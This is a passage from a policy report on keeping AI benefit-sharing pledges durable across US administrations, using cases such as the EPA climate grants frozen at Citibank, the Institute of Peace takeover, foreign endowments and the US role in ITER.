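A president who defied the law could break either clause, and secrecy would make a breach of the restraint clause hard to detect. In October 1984 Congress banned American intelligence agencies from funding the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. Members of Ronald Reagan's staff kept funding the rebels with money from foreign governments and from secret arms sales to Iran, and the scheme did not become public until late 1986. A rival that feared an AI-enabled attack might not wait that long to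 find out whether the United States was obeying the restraint clause.

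## Paying in advance: appropriations, escrow accounts and clawback

Congress can order an agency to give foreign universities computing time and then provide no money for it the following year. A president who wants a benefit-sharing pledge to last therefore has a reason to pay before an opponent takes office. The protection this gives depends on how far the payment has progressed by then. In the largest American attempt so far, the Biden administration moved $20 billion into the recipients' bank accounts, and the Trump administration still stopped them from spending most of it.

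### From authorisation to payment

A pledge announced at a summit has no legal effect on the federal budget. The money has to go through five steps before another country receives it, and a later administration can interfere at each one.

| Step | What happens | What a later administration can do |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Congress creates a programme and may set a ceiling on its spending | Request no money for it |
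| Appropriation | Congress gives an agency legal authority to spend a sum | Ask Congress to cancel the sum, or withhold it |
| Apportionment | The White House budget office releases the sum to the agency in portions | Delay a portion or attach conditions |
| Obligation | The agency signs a grant, contract or other binding commitment | Refuse to sign, or terminate what an earlier administration signed |
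| Disbursement | The government pays the recipient | Hold up payments, or try to take money back |

The 2019 dispute over aid to Ukraine arose at the apportionment step. Congress had appropriated money for Ukraine's defence, but the White House budget office attached notes to its apportionments that stopped the Pentagon from committing about $214 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, concluded that the hold was illegal, but only after the administration had lifted it under political pressure.

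Obligation is the most important step legally because it commits the government to a particular recipient, but it is not final. Standard federal grant terms let an agency terminate an award that no longer serves its priorities, to the extent the law allows, and the Trump administration relied on this clause for many of its cancellations in 2025. The government can sometimes take money back even after it has been paid out. In February 2025 it paid New York City about $80 million for housing migrants, then withdrew the money from the city's bank account a week later.

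### Why pledges are "subject to appropriations"

American officials usually describe multi-year pledges as "subject to appropriations", because the Antideficiency Act forbids them to commit money that Congress has not yet provided. In 2016, for example, the Obama administration promised Israel $38 billion in military aid over ten years. The agreement could not oblige Congress to pay, so each year's share needed a new vote. Israel had enough support in both parties to win those votes, but a computing programme for foreign universities could not count on the same support.

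The type of funding also affects the risk. An agency has to obligate annual money by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends. Multi-year money stays available for longer, often two years for foreign aid, and Congress sometimes sets no deadline at all. Where there is a deadline, the agency generally has five more years after it to pay out the money it has obligated. Mandatory funding, such as Social Security's, comes from a standing law, often the one that creates the programme, and does not need a vote each year.

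A deadline for obligating money shortly before the next election may protect a pledge better than a later one, because it forces the officials who support the pledge to commit the money before they leave office. Any money they have not obligated by then passes to the next administration, which can refuse to commit it.

### Impoundment and the 2025 pocket rescission

Impoundment is when the executive withholds money that Congress has appropriated. Richard Nixon did this on a large scale, and Congress responded with the Impoundment Control Act of 1974. A president who wants to cancel appropriated money must now ask Congress to pass a rescission, a law cancelling it, and may withhold the money for up to 45 days of congressional session while Congress considers the request. If Congress does not pass the rescission in that time, the president must release the money.

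Rescission bills are easier to pass than most laws because the Act limits Senate debate on them, so supporters don't need 60 votes. In July 2025 Congress used this procedure to cancel about $9 billion, most of it foreign aid. The Senate vote was 51 to 48.

At the end of August 2025 Trump proposed to cancel another $4.9 billion in foreign aid. The Impoundment Control Act lets a president withhold money for 45 days while Congress considers such a proposal. The money was due to expire on 30 September, before the 45 days ended, so he could withhold it until it expired whether or not Congress agreed. This is known as a pocket rescission. GAO considers it illegal because it lets a president cancel spending without Congress. The administration replied that the Act permits 45 days of withholding and does not prohibit a president from starting late in the year.

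Aid organisations sued, and a district judge ordered the administration to commit the money before it expired. On 26 September the Supreme Court suspended that order for the $4 billion still in dispute, with three justices dissenting. The majority thought the government had made a sufficient case that the Impoundment Control Act bars such suits under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law for challenging federal agencies. It also thought the likely harm to the president's conduct of foreign affairs outweighed the harm to the aid organisations. The Court called this view preliminary, but the money was due to expire four days later.

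Both reasons weaken benefit-sharing pledges. Sharing AI with other countries is part of foreign affairs, so the same balance of harms would tend to favour the president. And if recipients cannot sue, enforcement falls to the Comptroller General, who before 2025 had sued over an impoundment only once, in the 1970s. A foreign partner should therefore put little trust in money that an agency has not obligated by inauguration day.

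### The $20 billion at Citibank

The Biden administration avoided this danger with the Greenhouse Gas Reduction Fund. Congress created the fund in the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, with $27 billion in mandatory funding for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA had to obligate the money by 30 September 2024, five weeks before the presidential election. It awarded $20 billion to eight nonprofits to finance clean energy projects. The largest award, $6.97 billion, went to Climate United Fund.

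Grantees normally draw money from the Treasury as they need it. The EPA instead moved the whole $20 billion into Citibank accounts in the grantees' names, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review—Reviewed* explains. In December 2024, after Trump won the election, the EPA amended the grant agreements to make them harder to terminate. On paper, the money had completed all five steps.

The government still had a great deal of control over the accounts. In a court brief, Citibank (2025) said it ran them as a financial agent of the United States, under an agreement signed with the Treasury in September 2024. The bank owed the government a "fiduciary duty of loyalty" and had to follow the Treasury's lawful instructions. The EPA was also the secured party on the main accounts, like a lender with a claim on collateral, and could take exclusive control of an account by sending the bank a notice.

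The new administration terminated the grants 27 days after announcing its plans, and it did not need a court order at any point. On 12 February 2025 Lee Zeldin, the new EPA administrator, said that the agency would take control of the money. Five days later the FBI wrote to Citibank recommending a 30-day freeze because of possible fraud, and the bank complied. On 4 March the Treasury told the bank to pay out nothing for five more days. The EPA extended the pause "until further notice" on 10 March and terminated the grants the next day.

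### The case for and against the terminations

The EPA's main argument was about oversight. In a statement, the EPA (2025) complained of conflicts of interest, unqualified recipients and an arrangement that deliberately reduced its ability to supervise the money. Zeldin often cited an undercover video in which a former EPA employee compared the rush to spend before Trump took office to throwing "gold bars" off the Titanic. The government's lawyer, Yaakov Roth, argued at a hearing in February 2026 that it was reasonable to cut off the grants and start again with better controls, according to the Washington Examiner's *EPA and climate groups battle in court*.

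The government also warned that it could not recover the money once the grantees had spent it. It put the immediate risk at about $625 million and the eventual risk at up to $14 billion, according to the Clearinghouse's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank*.

The fraud allegation was weak. Phillis (2026) reports in *Trump wants the Supreme Court to let his EPA cancel billions* that when District Judge Tanya Chutkan asked for evidence, the EPA provided none and turned to more general concerns about oversight. The oversight argument was stronger, since an agency that has to answer for $20 billion has a legitimate interest in seeing where it goes. But that interest justified closer supervision more than ending every grant.

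Five of the grantees, with about $16 billion between them, sued. They argued that Congress had required the EPA to run the programme, so the agency could not dismantle it over a policy disagreement, and that the money in the accounts already belonged to them. On 15 April 2025 Chutkan issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case continues. It barred the EPA from carrying out the terminations and told Citibank to resume payments. The next day the federal appeals court in Washington suspended the part about payments.

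In September 2025 a three-judge appeals panel overturned the injunction, two to one. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A*, Judge Neomi Rao's opinion treated the dispute as "essentially contractual", which meant that most of the claims belonged in another court. Rao also considered the terminations a normal part of managing public funds. Judge Cornelia Pillard, dissenting, thought the grantees were asking the government to stop interfering with property they already owned. Both descriptions were plausible because the accounts carried the grantees' names but the bank took orders from the government.

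### Damages instead of the promised benefit

The other court was the US Court of Federal Claims, which handles contract claims under the Tucker Act and mainly awards damages. A district judge can order an agency to reverse a decision and can protect a grantee's funding while a case continues, but the claims court "has no power to compel EPA to do anything" (Chemnick and Clark, 2026, *4 takeaways from the DC Circuit’s big climate hearing*). In two emergency orders in 2025, on teacher training and health research grants, the Supreme Court indicated that disputes over cancelled grants generally belong in the claims court.

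The grantees' supporters argued that this mischaracterized the grantees' case. Georgetown law professor Gregory Klass distinguished an order that enforces a contract from one that stops officials from exceeding their legal powers (Klass 2026, *Brief of Amicus Curiae Contract Law Scholar Gregory Klass*). The grantees wanted the second kind, which is not a contract remedy.

Damages can still be a serious threat. A veteran EPA lawyer warned in 2025 that the terminations could lead to multibillion-dollar claims, as Chemnick and Guillén (2026) recall in *Biden’s flagship ‘green bank’ program may soon be back*. The Treasury pays such judgments from a permanent fund, so Congress doesn't have to vote for the money. But this also lets a determined administration end a programme and leave taxpayers to pay the damages years later, perhaps under another president.

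Damages are also hard to win. In a letter to the appeals court in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.*, Roth (2025) maintained that the terminations complied with the grant agreements and promised to contest any contract claim "vigorously". Some judges have held that a grant is not a contract under the Tucker Act if the government gets nothing in return, which could leave a recipient without a remedy in either court. Foreigners can sue in the claims court only if their own country lets Americans sue its government.

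The value of damages to an AI partner would depend on what it had lost. A university that had lost computing time could use the money to buy more from another supplier. Money would be a poor replacement for access to an American model that had no close substitute, or for three years of training that a partner's engineers had missed.

### Congress's repeal and the full court's ruling

While the first appeal was pending, Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's tax and spending law of July 2025. It repealed the section that had created the climate fund and rescinded the fund's "unobligated balances". The grantees took this to mean their money was safe, because the EPA had obligated all of it. The EPA argued that terminating the grants had made the unspent money unobligated again, and that Congress had then cancelled it. It also argued that it could not violate a statute that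 no longer existed.

The grantees' reading of the rescission is better. Under the EPA's reading, an agency could, by terminating grants beforehand, decide how much money Congress cancelled. The effect of the repeal is harder to judge, because the grantees' strongest argument was that the EPA had broken the law Congress repealed.

The full D.C. Circuit reheard the case and ruled on 4 August 2026. Its one-page judgment in *Climate United Fund v. Citibank, N.A.* (2026) upheld the ban on carrying out the terminations by six votes to four. The six judges held that the EPA had probably violated the 2022 law by trying to take back the money "based solely on a policy disagreement". Chief Judge Sri Srinivasan would have joined them if Congress had not repealed that law. The judges split five to five on the rest of the injunction, including the order to pay, which left those parts of the lower court's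 order in place.

Five judges thought the repeal probably did not affect money already in the grantees' accounts. Four thought it probably freed the EPA to terminate the grants now. Judge Patricia Millett took a middle position. She voted to block the original terminations, but noted that Congress had also cancelled the money for administering the programme, and doubted that a court could make the EPA spend other funds on running it.

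The ruling did not get the grantees their money. Later in August the court extended its suspension of the payments, and on 2 November both the EPA and Citibank asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. The EPA wants the justices to decide which court should hear such disputes and whether a repealed law can support an injunction. *EPA climate grants* (Johansson, 2026) reports that the justices had not decided by 3 December whether to take the case. A few days later 22 states backed the EPA in a brief, according to *AGs urge SC to let EPA reclaim $16B in climate grants* (Dickerson, 2026).

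If the justices take the case, the EPA's best chance is on the question of which court should hear the dispute. Columbia Law School's *A Big Win in Few Words* welcomed the August ruling but concedes that there is "good reason" to expect the Supreme Court to disagree with it. The grantees can reply that the 2025 orders concerned money still in the Treasury, while their money had already left it. If the justices turn the case down, the grantees could regain access to their accounts. Chemnick and Guillén report that by August 2026 the grantees had spent 18 months losing staff and shelving deals.

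### Designing an AI benefit fund

The freeze succeeded because of specific terms in the Citibank agreements, and a fund for sharing AI could use different terms. Congress would probably have to authorise the arrangement expressly, because under federal rules grantees are normally supposed to draw money only shortly before they spend it.

**Ownership should pass completely.** The law creating the fund could provide that the money becomes the recipient's property on transfer, with no security interest for any federal agency. A later dispute would look much more like a seizure of property than a contract dispute. The government would give up an easy way to recover misused money, so the fund would need an independent auditor with power to reclaim it for other recipients. Having an auditor would also address the EPA's best argument, that nobody could properly supervise the spending.

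**The escrow bank should be a neutral third party.** Citibank was the federal government's agent and owed it loyalty. Even an independent American bank might freeze an account after a letter from the FBI, since it has little to gain by refusing. Holding the money abroad would reduce that pressure.

Payments should depend on facts that an outsider can check. For example, a university might submit a bill for computing time, and the bank would pay it within ten days unless the auditor objected or a court ordered a freeze. The agreement should not let officials pause payments simply by announcing a review. The fund should cover its own running costs, so that Congress could not keep it from operating properly by cancelling an agency's administrative budget.

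An escrow for a restraint pledge, such as the deposit Patell and Guest propose, needs even stricter terms. If the bank had to follow the Treasury's instructions, the government could withdraw the deposit before breaking the promise. Someone outside the US government would also have to decide whether a violation had occurred, which is difficult when the evidence is secret.

**Money is safest once the final user has spent it.** According to the Climate Litigation Database, the appeals court confirmed in October 2026 that its suspension did not cover funds that one grantee, the Coalition for Green Capital, had withdrawn before the suspension began. Suppose an administration opens an AI fund 18 months before the next inauguration and the fund pays out at an even rate. By inauguration day, 15% of the money will have reached users if the fund is designed to last ten years, compared with half if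 it is designed to last three.

Speed has a political downside, though. The "gold bars" remark gave the EPA its most effective slogan, and Rao's opinion counted the December 2024 amendments against the grantees because the grantees had apparently given nothing in exchange for them. An administration would do better to write strong terms at the start and publish a payment schedule than to rush money out after losing an election.

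### Resistance at each stage of payment

Appropriated money that no agency has obligated has little protection against a president acting alone, as the pocket rescission showed. A signed grant is somewhat safer, because the recipient has a claim to damages. Controlled accounts like those at Citibank have protected money only in part. By early December 2026 the EPA had still not recovered it, but the grantees had been unable to use it for more than 21 months, so the administration had largely stopped the programme without winning the case. An outright transfer to an independent fund would probably be much safer.

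Unobligated money is less secure than an ordinary statute against a president with majorities in Congress, because the Senate can rescind it with 51 votes under a budget procedure that avoids the 60-vote rule. The Inflation Reduction Act and the 2025 law that repealed the climate fund both passed the Senate 51 to 50 under this procedure. A future Congress could also expressly cancel obligated money, which the 2025 law did not clearly do. Recipients might then win damages, or compensation if Congress had taken their property, but the programme would still end.

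A president who defies the courts can keep an American bank account frozen for as long as the bank obeys the president. Drawing out the litigation can do nearly as much harm. A foreign partner can limit that harm by spending the money early, for example on training engineers in the first year or on computers installed in its own country.

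## Endowments and trust funds at home and abroad

The Trump administration could freeze the climate grants at Citibank because the bank took instructions from the Treasury. An endowment avoids this weakness because the government transfers a lump sum once to trustees, who invest it and spend the returns, and sometimes the capital, on a stated purpose. Unlike money in escrow, the capital belongs to the trustees from the start, so the yearly payout doesn't need a vote in Congress or an official's signature.

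### Who owns and controls the money

A fund's founding documents may give the trustees full legal title but still let the government get the money back. The US Institute of Peace, which Congress founded in 1984 to study and teach peacemaking, had its own endowment, but its assets go to the Treasury if it dissolves. Under a clause like that, a government has a financial incentive to close the fund.

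The place of incorporation determines who can rewrite the fund's charter. In *Dartmouth College v. Woodward* (1819), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not take over a private college by amending its charter and adding trustees. The ruling rests on the Contract Clause, which binds only the states, and Congress can usually amend the charter of a corporation it created. A foundation in Switzerland has no owners and answers to a Swiss supervisory authority, so Congress can't amend its charter.

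The power to appoint trustees matters even more. American courts treat a corporation as part of the government for constitutional purposes if the government created it by special law, did so to further governmental objectives, and keeps permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. An AI fund that Congress created and whose board the president chose would meet all three conditions. Congress could most easily avoid this status by letting others appoint most of the board.

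Custody means physical control of the assets, normally by a bank. Under American sanctions law, a president who declares a national emergency can freeze foreign property held in the United States. After the Taliban took power in 2021, the US government froze about $7 billion that Afghanistan's central bank kept at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York.

| Fund | Legal home | Who chooses the trustees | After January 2025 |
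|---|---|---|---|
| US Institute of Peace | Washington, under a charter from Congress | The president, with Senate consent, for 12 of 15 seats | The administration took it over and ordered the transfer of its endowment |
| Fund for the Afghan People | Geneva, as a Swiss foundation | The US and Swiss governments have a seat each; two Afghan economists hold the others | The capital grew, but Afghans had seen little benefit |
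| Pacific trust funds | Set up under agreements with three island states | Committees with members from both governments | American contributions continued |
| Ukraine loan fund | The World Bank in Washington | The World Bank is the trustee | The money stayed outside the administration's control |
| US–Israel Binational Science Foundation | Jerusalem, under a 1972 agreement | Each government names half the board | It remained in operation |

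### The takeover of the Institute of Peace

The charter of the United States Institute of Peace called it an "independent nonprofit corporation". A president could dismiss a director only for serious failings, on the recommendation of eight directors, or with the agreement of four congressional committees. Private donors had given $15 million of the institute's $25 million endowment and another $70 million towards its headquarters. These protections achieved little, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia describes in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025).

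On 19 February 2025 Trump ordered the US Institute of Peace cut to its legal minimum. On 14 March the White House dismissed the appointed directors by email without giving reasons. The three directors who remained sat on the board because of their government jobs, and included Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth. They replaced the institute's president. Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, took over the headquarters on 17 March. DOGE officials had threatened the institute's private security firm with the loss of all its government contracts, and the firm's guards then used a key to enter the locked building. A bank that held an AI fund's money and also did business with the government could be threatened in the same way.

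By the end of March, Rubio and Hegseth had signed a resolution that moved the endowment's assets to the institute and the institute's assets to the federal property agency. The new management signed over the headquarters for no payment. On 19 May Judge Beryl Howell declared the takeover and the transfers void. An appeals panel suspended Howell's ruling on 27 June.

The D.C. Circuit's order in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025) bears directly on benefit sharing. The panel thought the institute probably exercised executive power, so the president had to be able to dismiss its directors. It cited the institute's efforts to broker peace abroad and its grants, fellowships and training for foreigners, which it called "soft-power initiatives". An AI benefit fund would do similar work. If a president appointed most of its board, the government could use this reasoning against the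 fund.

The ousted directors then asked the court to protect at least the institute's property while the appeal continued. They warned in their *Motion of Plaintiffs-Appellees for Partial Vacatur of Stay Pending Appeal* (United States Institute of Peace, 2025) that they might win but inherit an organisation with no assets. They also reported rats, leaks and graffiti at the headquarters. The court refused in November 2025, according to Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*. By December the State Department was using the building under an agreement with the institute's new management, Newsday reported.

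The directors' legal position has since worsened. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). As the lawyers Millar, Stamenova-Dancheva and Stein explain, the decision overturned the 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect the heads of independent agencies from dismissal. The directors had relied on that precedent only as a fallback, and they can still argue that the institute has no executive power. On 30 September the appeals court stopped the administration from carving Trump's name into the headquarters but left it in control of the institute, according to a comparison of press reports in The Stochastic Parrot's *The Court Blocked the Carving* (2026).

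### Funds that Washington does not control alone

The Fund for the Afghan People shows that money held abroad can survive a change of administration and still do little for its intended beneficiaries. In 2022 the Biden administration moved $3.5 billion of the frozen Afghan reserves to the fund, a new foundation in Geneva that banks with the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. The Afghan Fund (2026) announced that its assets rose from $3.94 billion to $4.11 billion during 2025, and that its trustees met in Washington in June 2026 and seated a new American member.

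Yet by early 2025 the fund had made no payments to benefit Afghans, according to WTOP's *The Taliban have no legal right to multibillion dollar Afghan fund* (2025). The trustees did not approve a policy for making payments until the June 2026 meeting. Reuters' *Audit fails to win U.S. backing* (2023) reported that the US Treasury had refused to support payments until the Afghan central bank reformed. The Treasury had good reason to keep money from the Taliban, but the case shows how a single government's trustee can obstruct a fund. In 2025 the US inspector general for Afghanistan suggested that the administration and Congress might consider taking the money back, Arab News reported. They had not done so by mid-2026. Because the money was Afghan to begin with, Trump had less reason to resent it than he would a gift from American taxpayers.

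The Ukraine loan is a better test of speed. On 10 December 2024, six weeks before Trump's inauguration, the Treasury paid $20 billion into a World Bank fund for Ukraine. This was the American share of a $50 billion loan from the G7 countries, which Ukraine's partners expect to recover from the income on frozen Russian assets. In March 2025 the new administration briefly suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine, but the loan money had already left the Treasury, and the administration apparently did not try to recover it. The World Bank is based in Washington, but its founding agreement protects its assets from seizure, and other governments hold most of the votes. However, the Ukraine fund was designed to spend its money, so it protects a payment over a few years but does not provide a lasting income.

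The United States and Israel endowed their Binational Science Foundation in equal shares in the 1970s and raised its capital to $100 million in 1984. The foundation pays for joint research from the returns, and no American administration has closed it. Its rules have still changed between administrations. In 2020 the first Trump administration and Israel opened its grants to research in Israeli settlements in the West Bank, and in 2023 the Biden administration stopped American scientific cooperation there. In the foundation's joint programme with the US National Science Foundation, the American researchers' share also depends on annual appropriations.

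The Pacific trust funds are part of the Compacts of Free Association, under which the United States gives Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau money in return for exclusive military access to their territory. In 2024 Congress approved more than $6 billion for the three countries through 2043, in yearly grants and contributions to trust funds. Trump's 2025 foreign aid review covered the compacts but did not affect their funding, according to GAO's *Compacts of Free Association* (2026). Micronesia and the Marshall Islands also received their money without interruption during that autumn's government shutdown.

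Even so, GAO found signs that American support was weakening. A hiring freeze halted the State Department's plans for a unit to manage the compacts, and late American appointments kept joint committees from discussing everything on their agendas. Officials from the islands said that other American aid, such as public health grants, had shrunk or ended. An administration could likewise leave an AI endowment alone while cutting other aid to the countries it serves. The compacts probably survived mainly because the Pentagon values the islands, so they are weak evidence of how a fund without military value would fare.

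### How much capital a pledge needs

Paying a fixed sum for ever requires capital equal to the yearly payment divided by the rate of return. At a 4% return, an endowment that pays $2 billion a year needs

$2 billion ÷ 0.04 = $50 billion.

If the trustees may also spend the capital, and the fund closes after 20 years, it needs much less:

$2 billion × (1 − 1.04⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.04 ≈ **$27 billion**.

Congress gave the 2022 climate fund about the same amount. A 20-year fund would last for five presidential terms and cost little more than half as much as a permanent one.

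Inflation raises both figures. If prices rise by about 2% a year and the payments have to keep pace, the return after inflation is only about 2%. The permanent fund then needs $100 billion and the 20-year fund about $33 billion.

Founders often put too little money into trust funds. In 2004 the United States set up funds for Micronesia and the Marshall Islands to replace most grants after 2023. GAO warned that the funds might not produce a sustainable income, and repeated the warning in *Compacts of Free Association* (2022). The 2023 agreements extended the grants for another 20 years. By November 2025 Micronesia's fund held $1.98 billion, which would earn about $79 million a year at 4%. If Congress let Micronesia's main American grant of $140 million a year end, the fund could replace little more than half of it without spending capital.

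### Borrowing against yearly pledges

A group of governments that cannot pay $27 billion at once can promise yearly payments and let a fund borrow against them. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm), a British charity launched in 2006, does this for vaccines. Donor governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over many years, often as many as 20. IFFIm sells bonds backed by those pledges and passes the cash to Gavi, the international vaccine alliance. It repays the investors as the donors' money arrives.

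Pledges of $2 billion a year for 20 years could support up to $27 billion of borrowing at 4% interest. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation (IFFIm) borrows less than its pledges are worth, in case some payments fall short. By the time a new government considers stopping its payments, Gavi has already spent much of the money, and a default would hurt bondholders and the government's own reputation as a borrower.

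The United States is not an IFFIm donor, and its usual promise to pay "subject to appropriations" would be poor security for a bond. Congress could solve this by passing one law that provides all 20 years of payments and makes them a binding debt. But the Treasury can usually borrow more cheaply than such a fund, so if Congress were willing to do that, it might as well endow the fund directly.

### Fixed sums in a much richer world

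An endowment that looks generous today could become trivial if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. In 20 years, an economy grows to 1.8 times its size at 3% a year, but to 38 times its size at 20% a year. In the faster case, a fixed payment of $2 billion would shrink to 1/38 of its original share of the economy. Ordinary inflation also erodes a fixed endowment, though more slowly. The Binational Science Foundation's $100 million buys about a third of what it did in 1984.

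If AI makes medicine and teaching much cheaper, a fixed payment of $2 billion will buy more of both, even if it becomes a smaller share of the world's income. Poor countries would benefit from the money, but it would fail as a way of sharing the gains from AI, because they would fall further behind the countries that owned the technology. Trustees can reduce this problem by investing in shares of companies around the world and paying out a percentage of the fund's value each year instead of a fixed sum.

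Shares in AI companies would follow the gains more closely, as long as the profits went to those companies and not to chip makers, power suppliers or customers. The fund's founders could buy the shares or persuade companies to donate them. But a fund that relied on these shares would give its recipients a financial reason to oppose limits on AI development, so it would fit badly with a restraint pledge.

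A compute entitlement, a right to some percentage of a country's or company's computing power, would grow with the technology. But trustees cannot store computing time, so somebody has to deliver it every year, and a later administration could block delivery through export controls. A safer design would let trustees use income from a broad range of shares to buy computing time from any supplier in any country. They would probably get less for their money than under a guaranteed entitlement, but no single government could stop them from buying it.

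### The objection from democratic oversight

Endowments are not subject to the yearly budget vote, which is one of the main ways elected politicians supervise spending. Voters cannot remove the trustees, who may pursue an outdated purpose or spend the money badly. The appeals panel in the Institute of Peace case raised a similar objection: "the people elected the President, not the removed board members". With the Afghan Fund, for example, the US inspector general, SIGAR, repeatedly tried and failed to find out what the trustees planned to pay for.

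When Congress creates a fund, it can answer part of the objection by stating the purpose narrowly, requiring public accounts and independent audits, and setting the fund to end after 20 years. It could also give an American auditor the right to inspect the books but not to stop payments. Recipient countries need supervision too. GAO found that Micronesia, the Marshall Islands and Palau had all submitted their required audits late since 2019.

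Giving elected officials more control over the trustees would address the remaining concerns, but it would also let a hostile president take control of the fund. The Institute of Peace had Senate-confirmed directors from both parties, and the president's power to appoint them helped the administration win its stay. For a benefit-sharing pledge, the best compromise is probably strict auditing and a board with a minority of US government trustees. Congress would have less control than it has over ordinary aid, and supporters should defend that trade-off openly when they ask Congress for the money.

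### How far an endowment would hold

A fund in Washington with a board chosen by the president offers almost no protection against a president acting alone. DOGE, for example, took over the Institute of Peace's headquarters 26 days after Trump's order. A president acting alone would find it hard to capture a foreign foundation with few American trustees and a foreign custodian, although an American trustee with a veto could still stop it from acting.

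Congress could go further by canceling contributions that the Treasury had not yet paid, dissolving a fund it had chartered, or taxing one based in the United States. In July 2025 it raised the tax on the investment income of the richest private universities from 1.4% to as much as 8%. Congress could not easily recover money that already belonged to a foreign foundation, but it could cut other aid to the foundation's recipients by the same amount.

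A president who ignored the courts could seize assets in the United States and impose sanctions on a foreign fund or its trustees. Many foreign banks would comply because they need access to dollars. Holding the capital in several countries and currencies would limit the damage, but it would also make the fund look like an attempt to put public money beyond the reach of American law, and the fund might then not get the votes it needed in Congress.

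## Jointly owned science and technology facilities

Governments can also commit themselves to a promise by building something together. If several countries jointly own a laboratory or a satellite network, a government that withdraws loses its share of something useful and may have to leave its money and equipment behind. Joint ownership is a form of tied hands because the loss falls only on a country that withdraws. For AI, the usual proposal is a computing centre that the United States would own with its allies, but the evidence comes from older projects in fusion, space, particle physics, satellites, uranium and fighter aircraft.

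Joint ownership can succeed in two ways. The facility can keep working after a partner leaves or turns hostile, and a partner can keep using the facility and receiving its share of the output. Some facilities have run for decades without serving a country that helped pay for them, so a facility's survival does not prove that joint ownership protected its owners, though people often treat it as proof.

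### How joint ownership is meant to hold a partner in

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has most of the usual protections. China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States own it jointly. Their *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) makes ITER a legal person that can hold property and gives it immunity in every member's territory, so a member would struggle to recover a magnet it had handed over.

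ITER's members pay mostly in finished parts. Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and the others 9.1% each, and about nine-tenths of contributions are in kind, according to NucNet. If only one member makes a part, the rest cannot easily finish the machine without that member. Paying in parts also creates supporters at home, because much of the money goes to domestic firms and laboratories. The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) found recipients of American ITER funding in 46 states.

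Under the exit clause, members could not give notice during the agreement's first ten years, which ended in October 2017, and the host can never leave. A withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the notice, and the departing member still owes its share of the construction cost.

The host physically controls the site, so other members want something in return for letting it have the facility. When Japan gave up its bid to host ITER in 2005, Europe agreed to support a Japanese director-general and to transfer work worth about 10% of the construction cost to Japanese suppliers. Europe and Japan also each promised €339 million for joint research in Japan, according to the European Commission.

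ITER's council needs unanimity to appoint the director-general, set the total budget or change how members split the costs. On most other matters, if members cannot reach consensus, they cast votes weighted by contribution. Unanimity gives every member a veto, which protects small partners but also lets a hostile government that remains a member block decisions.

The agreement is weak on enforcement. Disputes go to consultation and then mediation, and reach arbitration only if both sides agree. Under another clause, no member has to transfer equipment in breach of its own export control laws. A government can change those laws, so it could withhold a promised component and still claim to be complying.

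### ITER and the American budget

The United States has already left ITER once. The agreement on designing the reactor expired on 21 July 1998, and congressional negotiators told the Department of Energy not to extend it without written consent from the responsible committees. They provided $12.2 million to finish and close down the American work. The department added $7.1 million of its own, according to GAO's *Fusion Research* (1999), so leaving cost only $19.3 million.

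Europe, Japan and Russia continued the design at their planned level of spending. But the project's director worked at a joint site in San Diego, and the United States asked all ITER staff there to leave by the end of January 1999, as Fusion Program Notes' *ITER Plans to Move Forward* (1998) reported. The director moved to Germany, and the project survived partly because it had two other design centres outside the United States.

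*Abraham Announces U.S. Will Rejoin ITER* (American Institute of Physics, 2003) attributes the US exit from ITER in 1998 to worries about cost and management. The remaining partners then made the reactor smaller and cheaper, which addressed part of these concerns. In January 2003, President George W. Bush decided to rejoin.

The 2006 ITER agreement, which barred withdrawal for ten years, came into force on 24 October 2007. Two months later, Congress provided none of the $160 million that Bush had requested for the American contribution. It allowed $10.7 million for related research and forbade the Department of Energy to make up the difference from the rest of its fusion budget, according to AIP's *Senator Alexander Warns of $750 Million ITER Default* (2008). In a letter to ITER, published in Fusion Program Notes (2008), a senior official insisted that the United States was "firmly committed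 to meeting our obligations". The United States remained a member, as the bar required, but had almost stopped paying.

Senator Lamar Alexander warned that the default might cost $750 million. The agreement sets no such penalty, and Alexander may have meant the share of construction costs that a departing member owes. Fusion Program Notes reported that Congress later added $15.5 million, bringing the year's total to $26.2 million. The next year's funding was almost five times as high after adjusting for inflation. The treaty-like commitment probably helped, because it let supporters describe the cut as a broken promise, but domestic contracts probably helped too.

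Both of these reversals came from Congress, while the president's officials still supported ITER. The two have since switched positions. For 2026 the Trump administration requested $77.5 million, but Congress provided $170.7 million. The Department of Energy's *Fusion Energy Sciences FY 2027 Congressional Justification* repeats the $77.5 million request, with "no cash contribution", while officials reassess ITER's place in American strategy. The Office of Management and Budget calls the project "overbudget" and wants to move the savings to domestic fusion.

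The department's figures show how slowly a country can meet an obligation without renouncing it. Washington has put the total American contribution at $6.5 billion and had appropriated about $3.28 billion by 2026. At $77.5 million a year, the rest would take

$3.22 billion ÷ $77.5 million ≈ **42 years**.

The ITER agreement lasts 35 years from 2007, and the members can extend it by up to ten years. On that schedule, American parts would still be arriving after ITER had closed.

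The ITER parts already in France are safer from a change of administration than those the United States has yet to deliver. The United States finished delivering the central solenoid, the magnet at the core of the machine, in April 2026, according to US ITER's *U.S. completes third technical system for ITER* (2026). Ten of the thirteen systems it is responsible for remain unfinished. The other six members joined by treaty, but the United States joined by congressional-executive agreement, so a president could probably give notice of withdrawal without Congress. Notice given in 2027 would take effect at the end of 2028, just before the next inauguration.

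### The International Space Station

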